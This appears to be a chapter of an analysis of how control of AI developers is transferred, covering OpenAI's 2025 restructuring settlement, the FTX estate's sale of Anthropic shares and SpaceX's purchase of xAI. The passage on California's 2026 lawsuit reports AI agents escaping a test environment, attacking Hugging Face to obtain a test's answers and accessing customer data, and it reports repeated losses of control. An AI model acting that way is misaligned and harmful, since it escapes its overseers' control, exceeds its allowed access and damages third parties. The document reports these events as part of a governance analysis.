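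A seller can't solve this problem by increasing the weight on safety, because that also increases the reward for manipulating the tests. A minimum standard is less sensitive to errors, since the tests only have to show whether a buyer is above or below one level. Buyers far from that level will usually get the right result even if the tests are crude. For now, this is a good reason to screen buyers of AI developers instead of scoring them, though scoring would work better if safety were easy to measure.

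## OpenAI: a demand for an auction and a settlement with two attorneys general

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether OpenAI could reorganise itself, and on what terms. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owned a competitor, wanted them to make OpenAI accept competing bids. The attorneys general instead negotiated with OpenAI's existing leaders and obtained a list of conditions. Almost thirteen months later California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public.

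### What the nonprofit owned

When OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Investors' profits were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore had both control of the business and a right to most of its profits if it succeeded on an enormous scale.

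Both belonged to a charity, and a charity's directors hold its property for a public purpose. They can't give it to private owners. If they sell it, they have to get fair value and use the proceeds for the same purpose. Without this rule, managers could build a business with donations and tax exemptions, then sell it cheaply to themselves and their investors.

Members of the public can't easily police such a sale, so the state attorney general does it for them. In OpenAI's case, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

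Fair value was very hard to work out. Suppose OpenAI's investors could together collect $500 billion before reaching their caps. If the company eventually earns $400 billion for its owners, the nonprofit gets nothing, but if it earns $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9.5 trillion. Ignoring any discount for delay, an appraiser who gives the second outcome a 1% chance would value the nonprofit's claim at $95 billion, while one who gives it a 10% chance would value it at $950 billion. The power to run OpenAI is even harder to value because it produces no separate income.

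### CareFirst, a sale that failed on both price and mission

State regulators had handled similar questions in health insurance, where many nonprofit Blue Cross plans became for-profit companies. In 2001 CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland and nearby areas, agreed to convert and sell itself to WellPoint, a large commercial insurer. The price eventually reached $1.37 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the sale in March 2003.

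Larsen found that the price was below fair value and that CareFirst's board had not run a proper contest between the two bidders, WellPoint and Trigon. CareFirst's executives stood to receive large bonuses from the merger. He also found that CareFirst hadn't shown why it needed to convert, and that its board had neglected its duties to the company's nonprofit mission. WellPoint could have resolved the objection to the price by paying more, but that would not have resolved the objections about the need to convert and the board's neglect of the mission.

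Two companies had bid for CareFirst, but the charity didn't get a fair price. Bidding protects a charity only if the people running the sale want the best offer to win. Larsen could also block the sale by withholding his approval, a power that the attorneys general in the OpenAI case largely lacked.

### Musk's request and his offer

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses. The nonprofit would give up control, receive shares in return and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Independent financial advisers would help determine how many shares it got.

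Delaware had already opened its review of the plan that October. California had also sent OpenAI questions about asset transfers, its restructuring plans and the value of its assets, with answers due by 8 January 2025, as The Markup (2025) reported.

In January 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to the two attorneys general and asked them to require competitive bidding for OpenAI's charitable assets. The concern was a conflict of interest. OpenAI's leaders would give up the charity's control of the company and then run the company themselves, so they had little reason to insist on a high price.

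On 10 February an investor group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. Toberoff said the group would match or beat any higher offer. Four days later OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid an attempt to disrupt a competitor.

The offer was also conditional. Two days before the refusal, Musk's lawyers had told a federal court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI called off the conversion. In April, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that the attorney general had misunderstood the bid, and that Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI countersued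 that month, calling the offer a sham.

It is hard to say whether the $97.4 billion offer was generous. Investors valued the whole company at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025, so the offer was about 62% of the first valuation and 32% of the second.

### How the plan changed

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan, which would have taken control away from the nonprofit. Musk's group had offered to buy that control. OpenAI said it decided that the nonprofit would keep control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

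In an April petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general to investigate and to have OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent nonprofit institutions. Ten days after the May announcement, OpenAI told California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) still made a similar proposal in July.

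In the final deal, reached in October, the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Early proposals would reportedly have given it between 10% and 20%. The Foundation also promised to spend $25 billion on health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

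Microsoft had to agree too, because it held rights that a reorganisation or a sale would affect. It stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI is verified to have achieved human-level AI, whichever comes first. An outside buyer would have had to account for Microsoft's rights when valuing control of OpenAI.

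Neither attorney general formally approved the deal. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed an agreement with OpenAI in which he promised not to object.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The table is based on that agreement (the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025) and Delaware's announcement. In the table, "the company" means the new public benefit corporation.

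| Subject | Terms | State |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit | California |
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Both |
| Sales and share issues | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or material assets, change its mission, or issue most kinds of new shares that can vote for directors | California |
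| Boards | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, are not on the company's board | Both |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests | Both |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures or halt a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Both |
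| Notice | The attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of California | California |
| Notice | The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance | Delaware |
| Monitoring | Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year; the company publishes a progress report every year | California |
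| Location | Both headquarters stay in California, subject to the boards' legal duties | California |

Neither document gives a percentage stake or a valuation. California used its own advisers in its review, then accepted OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. The Foundation's $25 billion pledge isn't in either document, so an attorney general would need another legal basis to enforce it.

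The condition about headquarters has little to do with safety or fair value, but Bonta listed it among his achievements in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The condition is a much milder form of the unrelated concessions that the FCC obtained from Skydance.

### How far these terms resemble licence conditions

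Some of the terms are as easy to check as a licence condition. For example, the nonprofit had to add a director by October 2026. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published a year after it was signed. California's wording refers to a "current" director, which perhaps meant that an existing director should leave the company's board, but even the critics accept that the new appointment was enough.

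But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so when they supervise the company, they are mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI has met this condition without doing much to serve its purpose, as DISH did with its coverage targets.

Other terms are too vague to test. OpenAI must have "robust" policies on conflicts of interest and must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI made with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, when OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another director all held equity in Cerebras. Critics call this self-dealing. A court would find it hard to say whether OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies were robust enough, because the agreement sets no standard for them.

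*OpenAI Report Card* also overstates one of the duties by asserting that the agreement requires the Foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources. The agreement doesn't mention staff for the committee, but it requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore get the committee the experts it needs, but most of its members also direct the company that would have to provide them. The critics also object that OpenAI has removed safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams over about two years. The agreement doesn't protect any team, and it protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so rewriting a summary of the mission elsewhere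 would not necessarily be a breach.

California can enforce the agreement in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. California can also use its ordinary powers over charities. A regulator that can cancel a licence has a stronger threat, though it may be reluctant to carry it out. Undoing OpenAI's restructuring would be harder than cancelling a licence, because investors have since relied on it.

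Delaware's conditions depend more on company law. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. Under Delaware law, it is mainly the larger stockholders of a public benefit corporation who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. The Foundation has the clearest duty of any stockholder to sue, but it would be suing a board made up mostly of its own directors.

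Unlike a licence condition, much of the agreement might not bind a buyer. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors and most of its vetoes last only as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N, which its board may give up. The attorney general would get only 21 days' notice, whereas Delaware's review of the 2025 plan took over a year.

The notice rules help California's attorney general somewhat. The 21 days don't begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the nonprofit has to pay for any experts he hires. But the agreement doesn't let him veto a sale. If he thought a buyer was unfit, he would have to persuade a judge, probably within weeks, that the nonprofit's directors were breaking charity law by agreeing to sell.

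### Would bids have revealed the right price?

Musk's side had a good argument that appraisals based on share prices don't measure what control of OpenAI is worth. Advisers can estimate the value of the company's shares from what investors pay for them, but those investors were not buying control. A bidder for control has to put a figure on it, so even an offer that OpenAI was certain to refuse gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with the company's own.

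The early proposals of 10% to 20% would have given the nonprofit $30 billion to $60 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. It ended up with far more and kept control. The offer, the petition, Musk's lawsuit, the attorneys general and the rise in OpenAI's value during 2025 may all have helped, but nobody can separate their effects.

The October deal didn't sell control of OpenAI, so nobody needed to price control, as the company's defenders can point out. But the nonprofit did exchange its claim on profits above the caps for ordinary shares. In the earlier example, the old claim pays nothing if OpenAI earns $400 billion for its owners and $9.5 trillion if it earns $10 trillion. A 26% stake pays $104 billion in the first case and $2.6 trillion in the second.

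| Chance that OpenAI earns $10 trillion | Average value of the old claim | Average value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95 billion | $129 billion |
| 10% | $950 billion | $354 billion |

Leaving out the warrant, the exchange is good for the nonprofit if the chance of enormous success is below about 1.5%, and bad if it is higher. The example is invented, and the real caps were more complicated. But it shows why people who expected AI to transform the economy thought, as Mowshowitz argued, that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company. The attorneys general could in principle have tested the price of the profit claim the nonprofit was giving up by asking outsiders to bid for that claim alone, without transferring control.

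A single offer would have been weak evidence of value even if everyone had believed it. OpenAI's board refused the $97.4 billion offer from Musk's group before any other bidder came forward, so it showed at most how much one group was willing to offer at first.

### A rival's reasons for bidding

There was also good reason to doubt that the offer was serious. Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI and would benefit if OpenAI's restructuring was delayed. In March 2025, OpenAI's investors agreed to provide up to $40 billion, but they could cut this to as little as $20 billion if the company didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year. A rival could therefore do OpenAI a lot of damage by delaying the restructuring with an offer it never had to honour.

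A sincere offer from a rival would raise a different problem, because auction theorists have shown that a bidder will pay extra to keep an asset from a competitor or to eliminate the competitor. If Musk's group had won with the highest bid, part of its price might have reflected the benefit to xAI of having one fewer rival, and that loss of competition would hurt customers.

Musk's supporters can answer that the conditions on his offer were consistent. He objected to insiders buying control of a charity, so he offered to pay more than they would if control was for sale, and to withdraw his offer if it wasn't. Google's 2008 bid was also partly meant to obtain something other than the licences. But Google would have had to buy the licences if nobody had outbid it, whereas Musk's group could withdraw and had put down no deposit with the charity.

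This suggests that the attorneys general could have tested whether Musk was serious by inviting binding offers, with proof of finance and a deposit that a bidder would lose by pulling out. The fear of obstruction is a strong reason not to treat the February offer as OpenAI's market price, but a weaker reason to refuse an auction with proper rules. Even a well-run auction, though, would have taken time that xAI could use.

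### Whether control should have a price at all

In a December 2024 court brief, Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, argued that a charity bound to put safety first should not give up control of such a powerful technology to a for-profit company at any price. OpenAI's nonprofit had promised, for example, to stop competing with a careful rival close to building human-level AI and to help it instead. Encode thought a for-profit company would have much less reason to keep that promise.

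A charity that sells a building can buy another one, but OpenAI's nonprofit probably couldn't have bought control of another frontier developer, because none was for sale. If it had sold control of OpenAI for $97.4 billion, it could have paid for a huge amount of safety research, but it couldn't have used the money to make OpenAI delay a dangerous model. Fair value would have protected the nonprofit's wealth, but its purpose depended on controlling OpenAI.

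The attorneys general largely accepted this conclusion. Jennings said her three aims were to keep the nonprofit in control, give priority to safety, and ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly. In the auction models of Jehiel and colleagues, too, a seller sometimes does best by keeping the asset. But keeping control is useful only if the nonprofit exercises it. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

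Weissman's claim is too strong. The nonprofit's board used its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was back within five days, after almost all the employees threatened to leave. This episode is awkward for both sides because it suggests that a nonprofit can have every legal right to direct an AI developer and still be unable to do it. It also suggests that Musk's group might have paid $97.4 billion for a right that OpenAI's staff could have made worthless.

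### Nobody compared OpenAI's leaders with anyone else

The attorneys general asked whether OpenAI's plan was lawful, fair to the nonprofit and safe enough, but not whether different people would look after the charity's assets better. OpenAI's existing directors proposed every version of the plan and remained in charge under the last one. The petitioners had suggested an independent nonprofit as an alternative, but the attorneys general negotiated only with OpenAI.

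A legal reason for this is that an attorney general supervises a charity's directors and can ask a court to remove them for misconduct, but can't replace them just because better candidates exist. The 1952 ban on comparing buyers limits the FCC in a similar way. If Bonta had been free to choose who ran OpenAI, the practical objections to the Avco procedure would have applied too. Companies and politicians with an interest in AI would have lobbied him.

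The process was closer to the sale of WHAS, in which the FCC refused one buyer and the owners looked for another. OpenAI's first plan met resistance, so the company proposed a second that left the nonprofit in control, and then agreed to further conditions. The final version was much better for the nonprofit than the first. But the attorneys general didn't announce a standard in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the final plan was the best they could have obtained or just the first they were willing to accept. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics immediately found the deal "full of holes".

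### A verdict about a deadline

Musk's lawsuit might have settled some of these questions. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a charity and then used the charity to build a business for private gain. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial. The trial ended in May 2026 with a verdict against Musk because he had sued too late.

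The verdict rested on the filing deadline, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether the nonprofit had received fair value. Musk appealed. An appeal on the deadline could at most reopen the case, and a ruling on the merits would probably take a long time. Donors are an unreliable check on a charity, because they may not learn enough to sue until it is too late, and a donor who owns a competitor has mixed motives.

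The trial still produced evidence that others could use. A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations cited it in asking Bonta to revisit his agreement (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The agreement may allow this, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If the trial showed that OpenAI had withheld something material, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

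### California's suit over safeguards

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents had apparently been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets.

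The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The company has also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

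OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

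The state brought its two claims under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which Bonta was free to use because the 2025 agreement reserved all his rights. Both laws would apply to OpenAI even if it had never been a charity or made an agreement with anyone, so the suit could succeed without testing whether a court will enforce the 2025 conditions.

If the allegations are right, those conditions did little to prevent the problem they were meant to address. The safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have demanded a more secure test environment. But it couldn't respond to the escaped agents until someone at OpenAI noticed them. The conditions give the committee's chair the same information as the company's directors, which is of little use if the directors haven't been told either. California has now sued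 the OpenAI Foundation along with the company, although the 2025 settlement relied on the Foundation to keep the company safe.

The monitoring terms look weak too. OpenAI had agreed to quarterly meetings and to give the attorney general's office "timely information about its operations". Yet the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The department complained that OpenAI had responded with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A precise duty would have been easier to enforce. The FCC's settlement with Verizon, for example, set a 15-day deadline for disclosing any breach. The OpenAI agreement sets no similar deadline for disclosing that a model has escaped.

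The suit suggests that the people who kept control needed closer supervision than the agreement provided, but it does not show that an auction would have produced a safer owner. If OpenAI is right that other developers have the same problem, a new owner might have run the same tests with the same results. Musk's group had made no safety commitment to compare with OpenAI's, and the attorneys general had not asked for one.

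California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could set exact rules for testing and monitoring, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it broke them. That would be closer to a licence condition than most of what California obtained in 2025.

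## The sale of FTX's shares in Anthropic, 2024

The managers of a bankrupt company usually have to sell its assets for as much as they can get, to repay its creditors. In 2024 this duty applied to FTX's shares in Anthropic, which made up about 8% of the company. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could refuse an offer of $97.4 billion because nothing obliged them to sell.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had paid $500 million for its Anthropic shares. After it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the insolvency specialists managing its property for creditors sold the shares in two batches for about $1.34 billion. The shares carried no voting rights, so the sale didn't change control of Anthropic. But Anthropic's founders reportedly refused Saudi buyers, which makes this a rare case of buyers being screened in a court-supervised sale.

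### What a bankrupt estate owes its creditors

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate sell major assets after it has notified creditors and a judge has approved the sale. The judge mostly checks that the estate's managers had a sound business reason for selling, advertised the sale properly and dealt honestly with the buyer.

Many bankruptcy estates hold a full auction. Everstream Solutions, a bankrupt fibre network company, asked the court in its *Motion of Debtors for Order (I) Approving (A) Bidding Procedures* (2025) to approve bidding rules, an opening bidder, an auction and a hearing on the result. The opening bidder, called a stalking horse, sets a minimum price and typically receives a fee if someone outbids it.

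The estate is supposed to take the "highest or otherwise best" offer, which need not be the largest. Suppose one buyer offers $1 billion in cash, payable immediately. Another offers $1.1 billion, but there is a one-in-four chance that a regulator will block the purchase, and the estate could then resell the shares for only $600 million. The second offer is worth $975 million on average, so the estate should take the first.

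Judges still measure "best" mainly by what creditors receive. In November 2024 the trustee selling Infowars, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's media company, chose a bid from the satirical newspaper The Onion that included $1.75 million in cash over a rival's bid of $3.5 million. Jones owed most of his debts to families of children murdered at Sandy Hook school. The families had agreed to give up part of their share, so the trustee calculated that the other creditors would receive more from The Onion's bid. The judge refused to approve the sale, partly because he thought a better auction could have raised more.

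A judge could approve a safer buyer's lower bid for an AI company if the riskier buyer's deal was likely to collapse. It would be much harder to justify taking less money just because the higher bidder might harm the public, since the estate's duty is to its creditors.

### How the estate sold the shares

In early February 2024 the estate asked for permission to sell the shares in portions, "at different times, and by different means", as Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reported. The estate planned to time the sales around Anthropic's fundraising. Judge John Dorsey of the Delaware bankruptcy court granted the request on 22 February, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024).

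Some customers objected that FTX had bought the shares with money embezzled from them, according to BTW Media. If they were right, they might have had a claim to the shares and the profit. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports that the two sides settled the objection by adding language to the judge's order about creditors' rights. The estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the court that the estate was selling the shares "as we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank".

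The table combines figures from Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, Bitcoinist and BeInCrypto (2024).

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | 22 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Shares | 29.5 million | 15 million |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452 million |
| Price per share | About $30 | About $30 |
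| Number of buyers | 24 | More than 20 |
| Largest buyer | ATIC Third International Investment, tied to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala: $500 million | G Squared, a venture capital fund: $135 million |
| Some other buyers | Jane Street, a trading firm: $100 million; funds managed by Fidelity: $44 million | Various venture capital and investment funds |

Creditors had only ten days after the filing, until 1 April, to object to the sale of the first batch of shares. The process took about four months, from the request for permission to the second filing.

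The estate sold at almost exactly the price investors had paid in Anthropic's latest funding round, which was $30.0045 a share according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reported that the estate was basing its price on Anthropic's last valuation. FTX's purchase price works out to about $11.23 a share, which matches the price in Anthropic's April 2022 round, although most news reports date the investment to 2021.

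The FTX estate charged the same price in May as in March, though more than 20 buyers took part each time, so the buyers probably competed for a place in the sale rather than on price. In its public offering in November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic advertised a range of $70 to $78 a share, then sold at $83 and increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

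Using the price from a recent funding round helped the estate because creditors and the judge could see where the number came from, and it wasn't obviously low. In February, Bloomberg had cited conflicting reports that valued Anthropic at $15 billion and $18.4 billion, and $30 a share implied a value close to the higher figure. But the sale added little price discovery, because it relied on a price that Anthropic had negotiated with other investors.

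### Who kept Saudi money out

On the day of the first filing, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors. Anthropic's executives cited national security, according to The Block's summary of that report. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* says that the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had told the bankers they wouldn't take Saudi money. The company, rather than the court or the government, therefore excluded Saudi investors. CryptoSlate mentioned a government review of foreign investment only as a possibility.

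The Amodeis took no part in the talks with buyers, but they could object to the result. PYMNTS describes a right to "challenge" investors, while The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* describes a right to reject them. The difference could matter a lot, because a judge who has to protect creditors might decide a challenge, whereas a veto would be final. Private companies commonly limit resale in the agreements their investors sign, and those limits often still apply when an investor goes bankrupt. The founders' power probably came from such an agreement, though no Saudi buyer seems to have tested it.

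The founders had no objection to other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala. ATIC then bought just under 3% of Anthropic, more than half of the first batch. None of the news reports explains why Abu Dhabi's money was acceptable and Saudi money wasn't. Voting power can't be the reason, since neither buyer would have had votes. Saudi Arabia was planning to invest $40 billion in AI, which might have made it look like a future competitor, but Abu Dhabi had large AI plans too. The founders may have known something about particular buyers that justified the distinction. Outsiders can't check, because a private company, unlike the FCC in a comparative hearing, doesn't have to give its reasons.

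The exclusion may have cost FTX's creditors nothing, because a seller that fixes the price and has enough buyers can lose one and still collect the same amount. In an auction with rising bids, excluding one rich bidder could lower the price a great deal. The conflict between strict screening and getting the best price would be much greater in the sale of a whole developer, which few buyers could afford.

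### Why the 2024 price says little about long-run value

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than 80 times the value implied by the early 2024 funding round. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplies the November valuation by FTX's exact share, 7.84%, to get $117.6 billion.

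That figure is too high, as EconoTimes acknowledges, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024 and FTX's would now be a smaller fraction of the total. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, gives a more plausible gain of $35 billion. That is about 26 times what the buyers paid, and it implies that the shares now make up between 2% and 3% of the company.

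Even a gain that large doesn't show $30 was a bad price at the time. An investor who gave this outcome a 4% chance, and expected the shares to be worthless otherwise, would have thought $30 about right. Most of Anthropic's growth came after the sale. Its revenue was $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, according to Oreskovic.

The estate also had less reason than an ordinary investor to wait before selling. It planned to repay customers what their accounts had been worth in dollars in November 2022. A customer owed $10,000 would still be owed $10,000, plus any interest, even if Anthropic's value rose a hundredfold. But if Anthropic failed, there might not be enough money to pay everyone. The estate already had $6.4 billion in cash and expected to repay customers in full, so it made sense to sell a risky asset.

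Customers who had held cryptocurrencies saw this differently, because prices had risen since 2022 and they wanted the gains. Fortune (2024) reported their anger when the same estate sold nearly $2 billion of the cryptocurrency Solana. One customer put the discount at 67%. Buyers couldn't resell those tokens for years, which explains part of the discount. A broker of bankruptcy claims made a more troubling complaint, pointing out that the investment firm Galaxy was helping the estate sell its assets while also buying some of them.

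The price in a forced sale therefore reflects the seller's position as well as the asset and, as with NextWave's licences, the date.

### How Anthropic's screen changed in 2025

In July 2025, sixteen months after the Saudi exclusion, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a message obtained by *WIRED* that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei admitted the investment would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

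Dario Amodei's main reason for seeking Gulf investment was the amount of money available, which he estimated at $100 billion or more. He thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the best AI companies without it. He had wanted the whole industry to refuse such money, but competitors were already taking it, and he thought that refusing it alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage and change little else. Anthropic would seek purely financial investment that gave investors no control. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, because a government could seize or exploit them.

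Critics said Anthropic's openness to Gulf investment broke a principle. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an "ethical reversal", and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with the company's founding promise to develop AI ethically. Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

The reversal on Emirati investment was smaller than it looked, since the founders had already accepted Mubadala as an investor in 2024. But in that sale, ATIC's $500 million went to FTX's creditors, and Anthropic neither received the money nor needed more of it. A company that raises money directly from a government may want more later, and so may avoid offending it, even if the government's shares carry no votes. Amodei acknowledged in his message that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf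 states this kind of influence.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. So cash was less scarce than Amodei had feared, though the company has also committed to spending several times that amount on computing.

Anthropic could change its mind because the screen was only its own policy. It had published no standard in 2024 that anyone could hold it to, and the public learned of both decisions through anonymous sources or a leak. A screen that protects the public from a developer's future owners would also have to bind the developer's managers, especially when they need money.

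### What non-voting shares can show about control

The FTX sale set a price for a share of Anthropic's profits, but not for control of the company. The 2026 offering didn't set a price for control either, even though it included voting shares. Anthropic charged its business partners the same price for non-voting Class N shares as it charged the public for voting Class A shares. Class A votes are worth little while the founders and the trust decide who sits on the board. Class N shares also generally convert to Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's registration statement. A company that accepts an investor because the investor's shares have no votes should therefore check whether the next owner will have voting rights.

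The sale also provides no evidence about whether selling to the highest bidder puts careless people in charge, because none of the buyers got any say over how Anthropic tests or releases models. The estate had no reason to assess whether Jane Street or ATIC would be a good owner of an AI developer.

The bankruptcy of a frontier developer itself would be a much harder test. The estate might own the model weights and have to sell them quickly, before researchers left and computing bills used up the cash. Unlike in 2024, there might be no healthy company whose founders could object to a buyer. The judge might then have to consider a high bid from a careless buyer.

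Congress has already made an exception of this kind for personal data. A bankrupt company that promised customers not to pass on their information generally can't break that promise in a sale unless a judge has considered the matter and an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed to advise. A similar rule for model weights could require a security review before any sale and let the judge reject a dangerous buyer even if creditors would receive less.

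## SpaceX's purchase of xAI and the law that governs such sales

SpaceX bought all of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. The deal apparently needed no official's approval, whereas FTX's managers needed a judge's permission to sell nonvoting shares. Elon Musk, who led both SpaceX and xAI, announced the purchase on 2 February, and it took effect the same day, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

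SpaceX paid mostly in its own shares. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash for each share instead, as domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal* reported. At that exchange ratio, the cash price implies about $527 for each SpaceX share.

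Musk directed xAI before the sale and still does, with 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX as of May 2026, so the sale transferred control only formally. But anyone else who wants to run xAI now has to buy it from SpaceX or win control of SpaceX.

### A price without a second bidder

The companies agreed on the price without competing bids. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the companies' separate valuations to unnamed people familiar with the deal and the combined figure of $1.25 trillion to a staff memo.

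Recent share sales provide a rough check on the merger's terms. *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal* (Singh, 2026) reports that investors had valued SpaceX at about $800 billion in late 2025 and xAI at $230 billion in January 2026. The merger terms therefore valued SpaceX 25% higher and xAI about 9% higher. At the earlier valuations, xAI's investors would have received about 22% of the combined company. They received 20%, a difference worth about $29 billion. SpaceX may have gained more value than xAI in the meantime, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but no outside bidder tested that.

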